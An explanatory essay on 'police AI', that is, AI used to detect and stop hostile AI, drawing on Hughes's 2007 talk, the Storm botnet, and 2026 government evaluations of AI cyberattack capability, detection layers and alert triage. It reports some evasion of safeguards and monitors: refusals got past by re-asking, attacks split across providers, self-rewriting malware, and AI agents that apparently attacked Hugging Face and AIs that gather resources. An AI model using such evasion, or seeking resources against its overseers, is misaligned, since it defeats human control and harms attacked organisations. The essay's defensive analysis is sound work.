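# Using AI to detect and stop hostile AI, and keeping the defending AI loyal

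## The proposal and where it came from

A police AI is an AI system that a human institution uses to find or stop other AI systems that do harm. James Hughes, a sociologist and bioethicist who ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, discussed the idea in September 2007 at the second Singularity Summit, a San Francisco conference about machines smarter than people. He argued that the world would probably need police AIs, but almost immediately doubted that people could control them. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, put the audience at about 600.

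Hughes's (2007) talk, *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, spends only a few sentences on police AI and also covers friendly AI, unemployment and the rights of robots. He assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, was likely to arrive and would probably be dangerous. He offered little support for the first assumption, beyond saying that he had probably believed it since he was twelve. But he wanted his listeners to take up a simpler threat immediately, programs that evolve on the world's networks and may never get smarter than a cockroach but are still pests. He took an example from that week's news.

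### The Storm Worm

The news was about Storm, the most widespread botnet of its type. A botnet is a network of computers that an attacker controls remotely through a program, called a bot, on each one. Holz, Steiner and colleagues (2008) worked out how Storm ran in *Measurements and Mitigation of Peer-to-Peer-based Botnets*. People installed the program by opening an attachment or clicking a link in an email disguised as a greeting card or news. Operators of older botnets sent commands through a central server, which the police could take offline once investigators had found it. Storm had no such server. Each infected computer calculated a search key from the date and a random number between 0 and 31, which gave 32 possible keys a day, and then looked for its key on a file-sharing network. The operators knew the keys in advance and left their commands there.

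Storm interested Hughes because it hit back. In August 2007 REN-ISAC, a security group for universities, warned its members that they risked an attack if they scanned their own networks for infections. In InformationWeek's *Storm Botnet Puts Up Defenses And Starts Attacking Back*, Doug Pearson, the group's technical director, explained that when a scan touched an infected computer, the rest of the botnet flooded the scanning computer with traffic, sometimes for more than a day. This is called a distributed denial-of-service attack. Later that year, in Dark Reading's *Massive botnet can launch denial-of-service attacks on those who threaten it*, Shane Coursen of the security firm Kaspersky Lab described a researcher who came under attack from 10,000 bots within five seconds of being discovered. In the same report, Josh Corman of IBM said he could not remember ever before seeing researchers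 afraid to investigate something.

Hughes presented all this as a sign of what software loose on the network could become, but it is weaker evidence than he made it sound. Storm belonged to criminals, who used it to send spam and run share-price swindles. Its counter-attack needed no intelligence, only a rule to flood anyone who scanned an infected machine, and it is unclear whether it had even that. Joe Stewart, a researcher at the firm SecureWorks who had followed Storm from the start, told The Register's *Universities warned of Storm Worm attacks* (2007) that the attacks looked automatic, because the flood began almost immediately after the scan. Later that year he told Dark Reading that he did not know. The software may have responded to behaviour typical of a researcher, or a person may have been reading the logs and launching the attacks by hand. In *The Storm Worm*, the security writer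 Bruce Schneier interpreted the attacks on anti-spam sites and Stewart's own website as the old human tactic of taking out the enemy's reconnaissance.

The line that makes Storm sound most like a mind, "the botnet knows you're a researcher", also has a mundane origin. Matt Sergeant, an anti-spam technologist, said it to Gaudin, who quoted him in *Storm Worm Botnet More Powerful Than Top Supercomputers* (2007). Hughes read it out together with Pearson's remarks, as though one person had said both.

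Still, Storm is a decent test case for a police force, since nobody could see the whole of it. Sergeant suspected it might include 50 million computers, Corman thought as many as 9 million, and Stewart said it had never passed 1 million. People eventually found a way to disrupt it without AI. Holz and his four co-authors ran a copy of the program in a sealed environment, let it search for a key, wiped the machine and repeated the process until they had all of that day's keys. Storm's network did not check who had published a command, so they could publish enough content of their own under those keys to crowd out the operators' commands. By their measurements, this could largely disable communication within the botnet. The weakness remained after the operators began encrypting their messages in October 2007.

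That counts against Hughes's hunch that the police would need AI, at least for the threats of 2007. But it is weaker evidence than it might have been, because the five researchers published in April 2008, more than fifteen months after the first Storm email in their archive, and their opponents had left a weakness they could exploit.

### The detectors and the elephant

A month before the summit, *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) had proposed international agencies with powers of inspection, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and backed by sanctions or even military force. Hughes was answering Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who in 2000 had urged the world to give up the most dangerous lines of research in genetics, nanotechnology and AI. Hughes shared Joy's fear but thought his remedy was hopeless,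 because no country would forgo the benefits.

Hughes saw that AI fits that pattern badly. Inspectors can visit a nuclear plant, but a dangerous program has no fixed site, so monitoring would have to cover the world's networks. He argued that much of this monitoring system already existed in the public and private groups that track computer viruses. Governments could link those groups with law enforcement and cyberwarfare agencies and have them look for "self-willed information architectures", meaning software that had acquired purposes of its own. He compared this with the World Health Organization's network for spotting new epidemics, which aims to identify a pathogen quickly and get vaccines out. The approach also had a practical advantage, since anti-virus software was the only defence on his list that he thought private customers might pay for.

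The comparison somewhat overstates what the anti-virus industry could do. Its software usually looked for the signatures of malicious files that somebody had already caught, and Holz and colleagues found that Storm's file changed every minute. Hughes was asking the same people to detect something no one had a sample of.

In the chapter he called for "highly automated systems" to do the watching. He went further at the summit, saying that any international police structure that looked for AI committing crimes on the world's networks would probably have to include AI as well, perhaps AI tied by loyalty to its human institutions in a way that the AI it hunted was not. William Gibson had already imagined a version with human officers in his novel *Neuromancer* (1984), in which the "Turing police" stop AIs from making themselves smarter than the law allows.

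Hughes then asked how powerful an AI the police could have, which he called a conundrum. He asked his audience to picture a soldier taking an elephant into battle and to consider how well the soldier can control it.

A police AI must be capable enough to find and beat the AI it hunts, but the more capable it is, the harder it is for people to check what it is doing or stop it. If people lose control above some level of ability, hostile AI above that level will go uncaught, because nobody will dare to deploy an AI that could catch it. Hughes drew this conclusion himself, saying that people might be unable to have security structures powerful enough for the threats. The alternative is to deploy the stronger AI anyway and trust in its loyalty. Hughes's elephant comparison fits this option better than he had time to explain, because a war elephant can cause a disaster by panicking, without changing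 sides.

Hughes did not argue for the premise that AI becomes harder to control as it becomes more capable, and the premise does not hold for every ability. A chess engine can beat any human player and is still easy to control. The premise's relevance to AI police therefore depends largely on whether police work requires general intelligence or a collection of narrow skills.

In the written abstract of the talk, Hughes tells governments and security firms to develop detectors and countermeasures (actions that block, contain or disable hostile AI), and adds that these "may or may not involve machine minds". That is more cautious than the "probably" he used in the talk. The two may not conflict, because a "machine mind" in the abstract is sentient and has a will of its own, while "AI" in the talk includes expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Hughes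 could have thought that the police would need clever software but might not need machine minds, though he said too little to settle it.

He also did not say how the loyalty would work, and some of his other remarks make it look doubtful. Earlier in the talk he had warned that a machine's motivations can drift and that a machine could edit them. In the chapter he expected moral rules written into an AI to work about as well as moral education does with people, although he allowed that designers might add secure constraints and failsafes. He was also uneasy about shackling a mind that might deserve rights. He suggested enhancing human intelligence so that people could keep up, and he ended by wondering whether the most powerful systems should need a licence.

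### What counts as hostile AI

Hughes used "AI" for anything from a pest to a superhuman mind, and a police force would need to be more exact. Narrow AI is built for one kind of task, such as flagging odd network traffic. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) defines an AGI as an AI that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including new ones. The paper draws a sharp line between narrow AI and AGI only for simplicity. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher whose proposals it surveys, holds that no clear division exists and that attempts to establish one have failed, which would complicate writing a law against unlicensed AGI. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software. It can be narrow or fairly general.

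Hostile AI is an AI system whose actions harm or attack people or their systems, whether or not a person directs it. "Hostile" describes the system's conduct and doesn't imply malice. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that a powerful AGI could threaten human survival simply by being indifferent to it. Rogue AI is hostile AI that no person controls. Bailey used Storm to illustrate what a rogue AI on the web might do, but Storm had owners who were making money from it.

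Hostile AI can come about in three ways, and the police would have a different job in each.

A criminal or a state may direct the hostile AI. Hughes meant this case when he said that AI could magnify the malicious and stupid intentions of the people who control it. His closest example is Storm, which is hardly AI. Because the offender is a person, ordinary detective work applies, and catching that person may end the attack.

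An AI may overstep while doing the job its owner gave it. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that narrow systems already do harm before a supervisor can react, and cite the automated trading that contributed to the 2010 stock-market "flash crash". They also imagine a more capable system whose only task is to answer questions, and which slants its answers to get more computing power and so improve its later answers. The owner in such a case means no harm and probably wants the system stopped, so police who can identify the owner may only need to call.

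Or an AI may pursue aims of its own. This is Hughes's self-willed AI, of which he had no actual example. Sotala and Yampolskiy report the argument for expecting it, which is that extra resources and continued existence help with almost any goal, so an AGI that reasons well about its goals will tend to copy itself, break into other machines and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. If that happened, there would be no operator to arrest and no owner able to call the system off, so the police would have to deal with the software itself, possibly in many copies.

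Investigators usually see an attack long before they learn its cause. After studying Storm for most of a year, Stewart could not tell whether a response was automatic or came from a person at a keyboard. A police AI would have to decide whether it was dealing with a thief's tool or an overzealous assistant, and it might have no better evidence than Stewart had.

### Policing, defence and safe design

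Policing means finding particular offenders and stopping them, under some authority. General cyber defence protects a system against any attacker without having to identify them. Pearson told InformationWeek that most companies kept their scanners on private networks, where Storm's flood could not reach them. This protected those companies well but did not stop Storm. Flooding Storm's mailboxes is closer to police work, because it targets and disables one offender. It also interferes with software on thousands of strangers' computers, so whoever does it needs the authority to do so.

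Making one's own AI safe is a separate task, which developers do by confining their systems or designing their goals with care. The AI police act when that work has failed or when another developer never did it.

Sotala and Yampolskiy think that good policing does not make safe design less urgent. They review several proposals to have AGIs guard other AGIs and conclude that these amount to variants of the proposals for building safe AGI, because guards with the wrong goals might unite against people instead of against the offenders. If they are right, most of the problem is keeping the guards loyal, which Hughes covered in only half a sentence.

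## Whether only machines can police machines

Hughes said that an international police force would probably have to use AI, but he did not argue for it. A lot depends on whether he was right, because a force that can do without AI has no elephant to control. Later writers supply the missing steps, and together they make an argument like this:

1. Hostile AI acts faster than people can respond.
2. It acts in more places at once than people can watch.
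3. Its plans may be beyond what people, or narrow AI, can follow.
4. No simpler means will prevent it or switch it off.
5. So the defence needs machines of comparable ability.

The evidence is best for speed and reach. Unfortunately for the argument, a defence can often answer both with fairly simple software.

### Speed

Fast attacks are older than capable AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer and infected more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. The previous record holder, Code Red, took fourteen hours to infect about 359,000 computers. People could not have stopped Slammer by hand in those first ten minutes. But Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in their study of how to detect AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, point out that a worm of this kind does the same thing on every machine, so a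 single patch can stop all the copies at once. The defence against such a worm needs to be automatic but doesn't need to be intelligent.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect AI agents to speed up the slow parts of an attack as well. Attackers now need months to prepare an operation against a well-defended target, because they have to research it, set up their own infrastructure and write code to exploit its weaknesses. Agents working in parallel could shorten this preparation, and the group thinks defences that rely on people for analysis may soon stop working. As evidence, they cite the security firm Palo Alto Networks, which found that the fastest quarter of attacks in 2025 took data out of victims' networks four times as fast as a year before. That fits their forecast but is weak support for it, because attackers could also have got faster for reasons that have little to do with AI.

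The best measurements of recent progress track the length of tasks that models can complete, which people easily confuse with speed. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, rates cyber tasks by how long a human expert would need and finds the longest ones a model can complete on its own. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had put the doubling time at 8 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the model had to succeed 80% of the time, within a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The trend extends beyond hacking. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now succeed more than 40% of the time on software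 tasks that take a person an hour, up from less than 5% in late 2023.

AISI's doubling time is based on how long tasks take an expert, so it doesn't measure how fast a model completes them. A model might take five minutes or all afternoon to do an expert's hour of work. Task length still affects the speed of an attack indirectly, because a model that can work longer on its own stops less often to wait for its operator, and each stop gives the defenders time.

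The clearest real case is from September 2025, when Anthropic, an AI company, detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic assessed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that AI agents did 80 to 90% of the work. People did the rest, so the operation sometimes moved at a human pace, which gave human defenders a chance to keep up.

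The speed premise is true of many single steps in an attack, but probably not yet of whole campaigns. It could become true of whole campaigns without a great leap in intelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that, other things being equal, an AGI that thought twice as fast as a person would beat that person at every intellectual task with a time limit.

### Reach

A team of human hackers can manage only so many break-ins at once, so even well-funded groups have to choose their targets. Mittelsteadt and colleagues think that agents could attack thousands of targets and tailor the attack to each one. Thirty organisations is far fewer than that. Tailoring attacks to thousands of targets would be new, but reaching that many would not, since the Storm botnet was on far more machines in 2007.

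The Storm botnet's size did not protect it, because the same trick worked against every infected computer. Attackers have begun to make their malware less uniform. In June 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team documented LAMEHUG, malware that Russian state-sponsored attackers were using against Ukrainian targets. It used a language model to generate commands during the attack instead of carrying a fixed set. If commands are generated anew for each intrusion, defenders can't count on one fix for all of them, and the number of intrusions depends mainly on how much computing the attackers can pay for.

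Attackers may not have to pay much. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) gives the cost of one long attempt at a simulated attack, with a limit of 100 million tokens. An attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download, run and modify). At those list prices, an attacker could buy about seventy attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's. The cheaper attempts did not get as far, and AISI warns that real computing costs may differ from list prices. Even so, no government could hire enough people to watch for attacks on that scale.

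This makes the reach premise fairly convincing, at least as a forecast, and it clearly supports automatic monitoring. It supports intelligent monitoring only to the extent that the attacks differ from one another. Spam filters, for example, handle enormous volumes of hostile mail, and people don't worry about their loyalty.

### Understanding

The case for powerful police AI therefore rests mostly on the claim that people and narrow AI will be unable to understand what hostile AI is doing. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) illustrates the problem with a 19th-century military leader who arrives in 1945 and learns of the Manhattan Project. He can watch the Allies process uranium on an enormous scale, but he knows only the physics of his own day and can't work out why they are doing it. Nielsen, a scientist who has written about neural networks, expects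 the same problem with AI much smarter than people, where the watchers might have perfect surveillance and still fail to recognise the danger. He also gives a historical example from the Second World War, when the German High Command underrated Britain's radar stations and put too little effort into destroying them.

This is a real worry, but the examples do not quite support the case for machine police. Nielsen grants that the visitor could tell from the project's secrecy and scale that something important was going on. That might be enough for a police force to step in and demand an explanation, although a force that halts everything it doesn't understand will halt a lot of harmless work. The visitor's problem is also ignorance, which a few physics lessons could fix. The German commanders were presumably as intelligent as the British ones and still missed the point of a radar station, so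 a police AI that is only as able as its target can miss things too.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues, drawing on AISI's results, report that models could barely manage apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023, but that the latest ones complete nearly all of those and up to 73% of expert-level tasks, which used to require about ten years of experience. AISI's "The Last Ones" is a simulated corporate network in which an attacker must get through 32 steps across roughly 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 it found that two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could complete 32-step attacks of this kind from start to finish without human help, although its simulated networks have no active defenders.

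These results are striking, but they provide little evidence about plans beyond human understanding. Experts built the network and know every way through it, and a test that people can write and mark in this way could never reveal a plan that nobody can follow. It can still show that a model is more skilled than most of the people who would have to watch it. That is already true of a model that matches someone with ten years of experience in breaking into networks, because few organisations employ such a person.

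The claim about narrow AI is easier to defend. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect hostile agents to stay below the thresholds at which security software flags unusual activity, and to blend in with legitimate agents on the same network. Software that only scores how odd each action looks will miss an attack made up of ordinary actions. To catch it, a person or a machine has to work out what the actions are for, which takes broader ability than flagging odd traffic.

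### How much AI the argument supports

"The defence needs AI" could mean that it needs some AI (perhaps a collection of narrow detectors), general AI, or AI as able as the offender. The last is the version in the argument above.

The need for speed and reach is a reason to use some AI, but not necessarily general AI. A detector that reacts in milliseconds and watches a million machines provides both, and it may be no more general than a chess program. The case for general AI depends on a modest version of the premise about understanding, which is that someone has to interpret an opponent's purposes and there are too few skilled people to do it. That version now looks reasonable.

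The claim that the police AI must be as capable as the offender rests on a further assumption, that only a mind as capable as the planner can follow the plan. This is often false. A weak chess player recognises checkmate as reliably as a grandmaster does, but only once it is on the board, and the police AI should ideally detect an attack well before it succeeds. How capable it needs to be therefore depends on how early it has to act and how much damage a late response would allow.

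Sotala and Yampolskiy reach the middle conclusion by a different argument, based on the power AGIs will hold. They are responding to people such as the economist Robin Hanson, who would rather bring AGIs into society under shared laws than worry about what the AGIs value. Hanson thinks people can live with AGIs that respect property rights. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that some AGIs may never adopt cooperative values, so any such plan needs strong enforcement. Even if AGIs gain power gradually, giving people time to adjust, they will eventually hold a great deal of it, so enforcement "could not be left to just humans or narrow AIs".

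The word "just" means that people and narrow tools can still be part of the force. The claim also doesn't require every police AI to match every offender. It applies to a world where AGIs already run much of what matters, and it is weaker while people can still cut off an AI's money and electricity.

Governments can restrain companies that are richer than the regulator and employ cleverer staff because executives fear prison and the courts can ultimately call on police and soldiers whom no company controls. A society that had handed its administration, economy and armed forces to AGIs would have lost that backing, leaving a human regulator much weaker. Sotala and Yampolskiy seem right about this, but they draw the uncomfortable lesson that somebody has to know how to build a safe AGI before there can be any AGI police.

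### Simpler means

All three versions of the conclusion fail if something simpler than police AI would do the job.

One option is to limit computing hardware. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a proposal by Berglas to outlaw more powerful processors and destroy existing ones, and they report that he later stopped believing it could work. Branwen argued more convincingly that progress in chips depends on a small number of very expensive factories, which governments could regulate easily and nobody could build in secret. Sotala and Yampolskiy reject all such proposals because the world has never permanently given up a general-purpose technology. That objection is fair against Berglas but weaker against Branwen, whose point holds even if nobody gives up computing. Chip factories have fixed locations, which Hughes found that software lacks, so human inspectors can visit them without help from AI.

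But limits on chips work slowly and don't affect the chips people already own. Hostile AI can also run on stolen machines, as Storm did. And developers keep finding ways to get more out of less hardware. Nielsen notes that GPT-3 was huge and very expensive when OpenAI released it in 2020, and that four years later many open models were far better, some of them fairly cheap to train. A cap on hardware might slow the growth of the threat and give the police longer to prepare, but it would not catch any hostile AI.

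Developers could instead stop misuse at the source. A company that runs its model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it, ban some of them, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. Anthropic could do all this when it found the attackers using Claude Code, but by then they had targeted about thirty organisations. A company can also miss part of an attack that uses another company's models. In February 2026 researchers discovered that attackers had got into Mexican government systems and water utilities by using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models together, so neither company could see the whole operation. Some of this prevention also relies on AI, since the safeguards on AISI's list include classifiers, narrow AI systems that sort harmful requests from harmless ones.

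A developer permanently loses these options once it releases a model's weights. The safeguards that remain are mostly training to refuse harmful requests, and they are weak. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusal by asking again a few times. After assessing the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, concluded that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however well they resist clever prompts.

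Nielsen expects a government ban on open-weight models to gain only a little time, because the know-how spreads anyway and each level of ability soon gets cheaper to reach. He also thinks that building safe systems won't stop other people from building unsafe ones. If so, prevention by developers reduces the number of cases that reach the police, but the cases that remain are the worst ones.

The bluntest ways to switch off an AI that has already spread, such as an internet shutdown or the electromagnetic pulse that researchers at RAND have considered, would also disrupt everyone else's computers.

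### Enhanced people, and people in the loop

Hughes's own alternative was to make people smarter. In the talk he called this intelligence amplification, a term he took from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He liked it because people already know how human beings think and can relate to them, and because some human beings are friendly to begin with. He hoped that enhancement would keep humanity one step ahead, or at least give it "a competitive chance against machine minds". He expected his audience to object that an AI might improve itself to godlike ability within seconds, and he answered that people should then talk about how to prevent that. But preventing it was already supposed to be the job of the police, so his answer leads back to the original problem.

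Sotala and Yampolskiy review proposals for human enhancement and find mind uploading the most promising. An upload is a human mind copied from the brain and run on a computer. It could run faster on better hardware and would avoid the limits of biological tissue. But the roboticist Hans Moravec, who proposed uploading, thought that uploads would come after AGI and would be weaker than AGI unless they changed into something radically non-human. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who supports connecting brains directly to computers, expected this to keep people level with AGIs for only a couple of extra decades. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that AGIs will probably outperform uploads at everything eventually, though uploads might help to control unsafe AGIs until somebody builds safe ones.

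The larger difficulty in 2026 is the pace of AI improvement. If AISI's estimate is even roughly right, the length of cyber task that a model can handle has been doubling about every five months. Nobody has a method for doubling a person's abilities even in fifty months.

Enhancing humans doesn't remove the problem of loyalty either. Sotala and Yampolskiy imagine an uploaded research team that thinks many times faster than everyone else, and write that its members would have to be extremely trustworthy because the group might hold tremendous power. Nielsen argues more generally that the danger of enhancement comes from the increase in power, whether the mind that gains it is biological or digital. A police officer with a greatly enhanced brain would therefore also be dangerous, although perhaps easier to read than a machine.

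Hughes's other suggestion was to keep human brains as part of the control mechanism. He thought it might be a good thing that researchers had made so little progress towards AGI and so much with limited systems that do what people ask. This suggestion has aged better, but a human in the mechanism can end up with very little to do. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe automatic defences against missiles and rockets in which the operator has a few seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. They also cite a worry that as doctors come to trust APACHE, a program that advises them, acting on its recommendations automatically may become common practice. In general, they expect autonomous systems to take over any broad field where the stakes are high, opponents compete and decisions must be fast. Police work against hostile AI fits that description, so it may be hard to keep humans in control of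 it.

People can still decide in advance which actions a police AI may take immediately and which need approval. For example, it could block a connection for an hour automatically but need a judge's approval to seize a company's servers. The attackers in September 2025 still involved people in 10 to 20% of the work, so for now both sides have pauses in which to think. These limits control how a police AI is used, but they don't help a force that wants to do without one.

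### How far ahead the police would be

Suppose the police do need a capable AI. AISI's comparison of open and closed models gives a rough idea of how much its ability could differ from that of the AI it must catch (the capability gap). The most obvious offender is someone running an open-weight model that no developer monitors, while the police would use the best closed model, whose weights its developer keeps private.

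In July 2026 AISI reported on two leading open-weight models. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On the long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 trailed closed models by nearly seven months. AISI put the overall gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

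If the length of task that the best models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a police model with a lead of g months can handle tasks 2^(g/4.7) times as long as the offender's model can. That factor is about 1.8 for a four-month lead and 2.8 for a seven-month lead. So when the offender's model can reliably do tasks that take an expert an hour, the police model can do tasks that take an expert about 1 hour 48 minutes to 2 hours 48 minutes. The 2025 gap of 6 to 10 months gives factors of about 2.4 to 4.4 at the same doubling time, so by this measure the police model's lead has shrunk.

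This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines a doubling time based on short tasks with a seven-month figure from the long simulations, which AISI treats as weaker evidence. On the short tasks alone, the factor is between 1.8 and 2.1. More importantly, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially outran the February estimate, so the true lead in the summer of 2026 was probably bigger than these numbers. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the next open model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, still performed significantly below the newest frontier models, although The Decoder reported that it beat GLM-5.2. The security company Irregular, in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, was more struck by how quickly the open models were following. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could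 solve any of its test of long attacks. Closed models solved some of it in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so a few months later.

It is also unclear how much a factor of two helps defenders. AISI measured how well models attack, and a model that can carry out a two-hour attack will not necessarily notice a one-hour attack by somebody else. The attacker may have seventy attempts for the price of one. The lead also helps only defenders who have access to the best closed models and use them before the open ones catch up. AISI describes the gap as time to prepare, which seems sensible. Four months is long enough for defenders to have the new model search their systems for weaknesses and to fix many of them, but too short to set up an international police force.

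All of this assumes that the offender has the older model. But a company has its newest model before any police force can get it, and that model may itself be the offender. This is plausible, since OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The police would then have no stronger model to use. They could use another copy of the same model, which would match the offender's ability but might well share the fault that made it offend. Or they could use an older model, but then the factor of 1.8 to 2.8 would favour the offender. Even a large lead built in advance may not be enough. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that a more sophisticated AGI might overcome even a network of AGIs a hundred times as intelligent as a network of people.

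If an AI must be as capable as the one it polices, only another copy of the newest model can police that model. If a weaker AI is enough, it needs some other advantage: more computing power, access to the target's records, or the ability to shut it down. A developer has all three when its model misbehaves on the developer's own servers. Anyone trying to stop a copy on someone else's machines has to find it first.

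## How AI could detect hostile AI

A detector has to infer hostility from the records an AI leaves on the machines it uses, such as logins, commands and network traffic. Different organisations hold different records, so who can catch a hostile AI depends on where it is working. A defending AI might look for an intrusion in progress, an agent on machines it isn't authorised to use, or customers misusing a company's model.

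### Traces and who can see them

An intruder has to get into a network, explore it, obtain passwords or keys, move to other machines and take data out. Most of these steps leave a record. Servers log connections, identity systems record logins, monitoring software on each machine logs commands, and network equipment logs the data that leaves. The victim's security staff can usually see most of these records, although a cloud company or another supplier may hold some of them.

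Older tools compare these records with the signatures of known attacks or with a baseline of normal activity. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to weaken both methods. In 2025 Google documented PROMPTFLUX, a malicious program containing instructions for a language model to rewrite the program's entire code every hour, so a signature would quickly go out of date. Baselines help detect human intruders partly because people have habits, but an agent can deliberately vary its habits. A language model can instead look for the intruder's purpose by reading different kinds of records together.

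It is unclear how far the older tools will fall behind. Mittelsteadt and colleagues think a significant gap is likely. But Elastic reviewed each stage of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and found that its existing rules already covered that type of behaviour. Elastic sells detection software, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and a rule that fires on an attack may also fire on a lot of harmless activity. Still, an agent that writes new code for every victim has to steal credentials and move between machines like any other intruder.

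An agent can also be somewhere it shouldn't be without an obvious break-in. Somebody may be running it on stolen computers, or an organisation's own agent may be acting outside its job. If the model runs elsewhere, the machine has to keep contacting it, as the LAMEHUG malware did. If the model runs on the machine, it uses a lot of processing power. Either way, commands may arrive faster than anyone could type them. The machine's owner, or a cloud company that rents it out, can look for these signs, but legitimate agents leave them too.

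Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose giving agents a persistent digital identity, a signed credential that names the agent's operator, model and permitted tasks. In their example, a hospital's agent contacts an insurer to file a claim, then starts asking for the patient's old records. The insurer's system can detect that the request is outside the agent's permitted tasks, block it and contact the hospital. An AI could also learn how each agent normally behaves.

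Attackers who run their own models won't register them. A missing credential would be a useful warning only once a good share of legitimate agents carried one. An agent that works through an ordinary web browser can also pass for a person. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 6 of 30 web-using agents, none of them malicious, disguised their traffic as human.

The company that serves a model has a better view than the victim or the owner of the machine, because it can see the customer's instructions, the model's answers and the tools the model used, and can compare many sessions from one account. A small classifier can screen every exchange with little compute. A larger model can then read a suspicious account's whole history and judge whether a series of innocent-looking tasks amounts to an attack.

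Attackers can limit what each provider sees by dividing the work between companies, as they did in Mexico. In a study that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, malicious coding jobs succeeded 43% of the time when the researchers split them between Llama 70B and Claude 3 Opus, but only 3% of the time when they used one model alone. If attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider can monitor it.

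Nobody can see everything. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an international exchange where model companies, cloud companies and others would pool their warnings. It resembles the network of virus-trackers and government agencies that Hughes wanted in 2007, except that the companies serving the models now hold some of the best evidence. Companies' dislike of sharing commercial secrets would hinder the exchange, as would privacy law, which limits what they can keep.

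### The case for putting detection first

The same paper, from May 2026, divides defence against hostile agents into four layers:

- **Delay:** slow the spread of AI tools with dangerous abilities.
- **Defend:** harden potential targets and give attackers fewer ways in.
- **Detect:** find hostile agents and learn what they are doing.
- **Disrupt:** impose costs on them and put them out of action.

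Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments and companies to prioritise detection, arguing that much of the rest of the defence depends on it, since nobody can disable an attacker's servers without first finding them. They also point out that researchers know very little about how to recognise agents that can attack on their own, because such agents are so new, and that governments have almost no data on how common they are.

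The dependence argument is good but incomplete, as they acknowledge. Secure programming, for example, protects a system even if no one detects the attacker. The lack of knowledge is a reason to fund research, but it doesn't show that detection will work well enough to deserve priority over the other layers.

Lohn's modelling of defences against large numbers of intelligent attackers suggests that a barrier can be useful even if an attacker eventually gets past it, because each failed attempt is another chance to catch the attacker. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attacker has to pass five barriers and can keep trying at each one until caught. Each attempt succeeds with probability s, and each failure gets the attacker caught and thrown out with probability d. The chance of passing one barrier is then s / (s + (1 − s)d).

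Suppose an attacker must pass five barriers and can retry each one until it is detected. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the detector catches 1% of failed attempts, the attacker has about a 92% chance of passing each barrier and about a 65% chance of passing all five. If the detector catches 5% of failed attempts, these chances fall to about 69% and 16%. The attacker then usually loses, even though the barriers are no stronger and the detector still misses 95% of failed attempts.

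This calculation assumes that every failure gives the defender a fresh chance to detect the agent. If the detector can't recognise what the agent is doing, the thousandth failure is no more likely to raise an alarm than the first. An agent that learns from its failures may also get better at avoiding attention. The calculation is therefore a stronger argument for using several different kinds of detector than for improving any single one.

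### A thousand alerts a day

The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which are the main practical problem when hostile activity is rare. Suppose a company serves a million sessions a day and ten of them are hostile. Its detector catches 99% of the hostile sessions and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of the others. On an average day it produces:

- 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 real alerts
- 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alerts

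That makes about 1,010 alerts a day, of which about 1% are real. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 168 hours a day, or 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Catching every hostile session would hardly change these figures, because a thousand false alerts would remain. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help far more, since about 9% of the alerts would then be real.

These figures are invented, but security teams already face a similar problem. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite research in which security centres received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and left 67% of them unreviewed, and another study which found that as many as 99% of alerts were false alarms in some workplaces. Alarms are even harder to interpret in industrial plants, because the same alarm can mean a cyberattack, a broken machine or normal variation in the process, and few plants employ people who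 understand both the computers and the machinery.

The obvious remedy is to have a second model check the first detector's alerts. The first detector examines a million sessions, so it has to use little compute on each. The second examines only a thousand, so the company can use a more capable model that looks up the context of each alert. Suppose it passes on 95% of the real alerts and dismisses 98% of the false ones.

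| Average per day | First stage only | With second stage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real alerts reaching people | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| False alerts reaching people | 1,000 | 20 |
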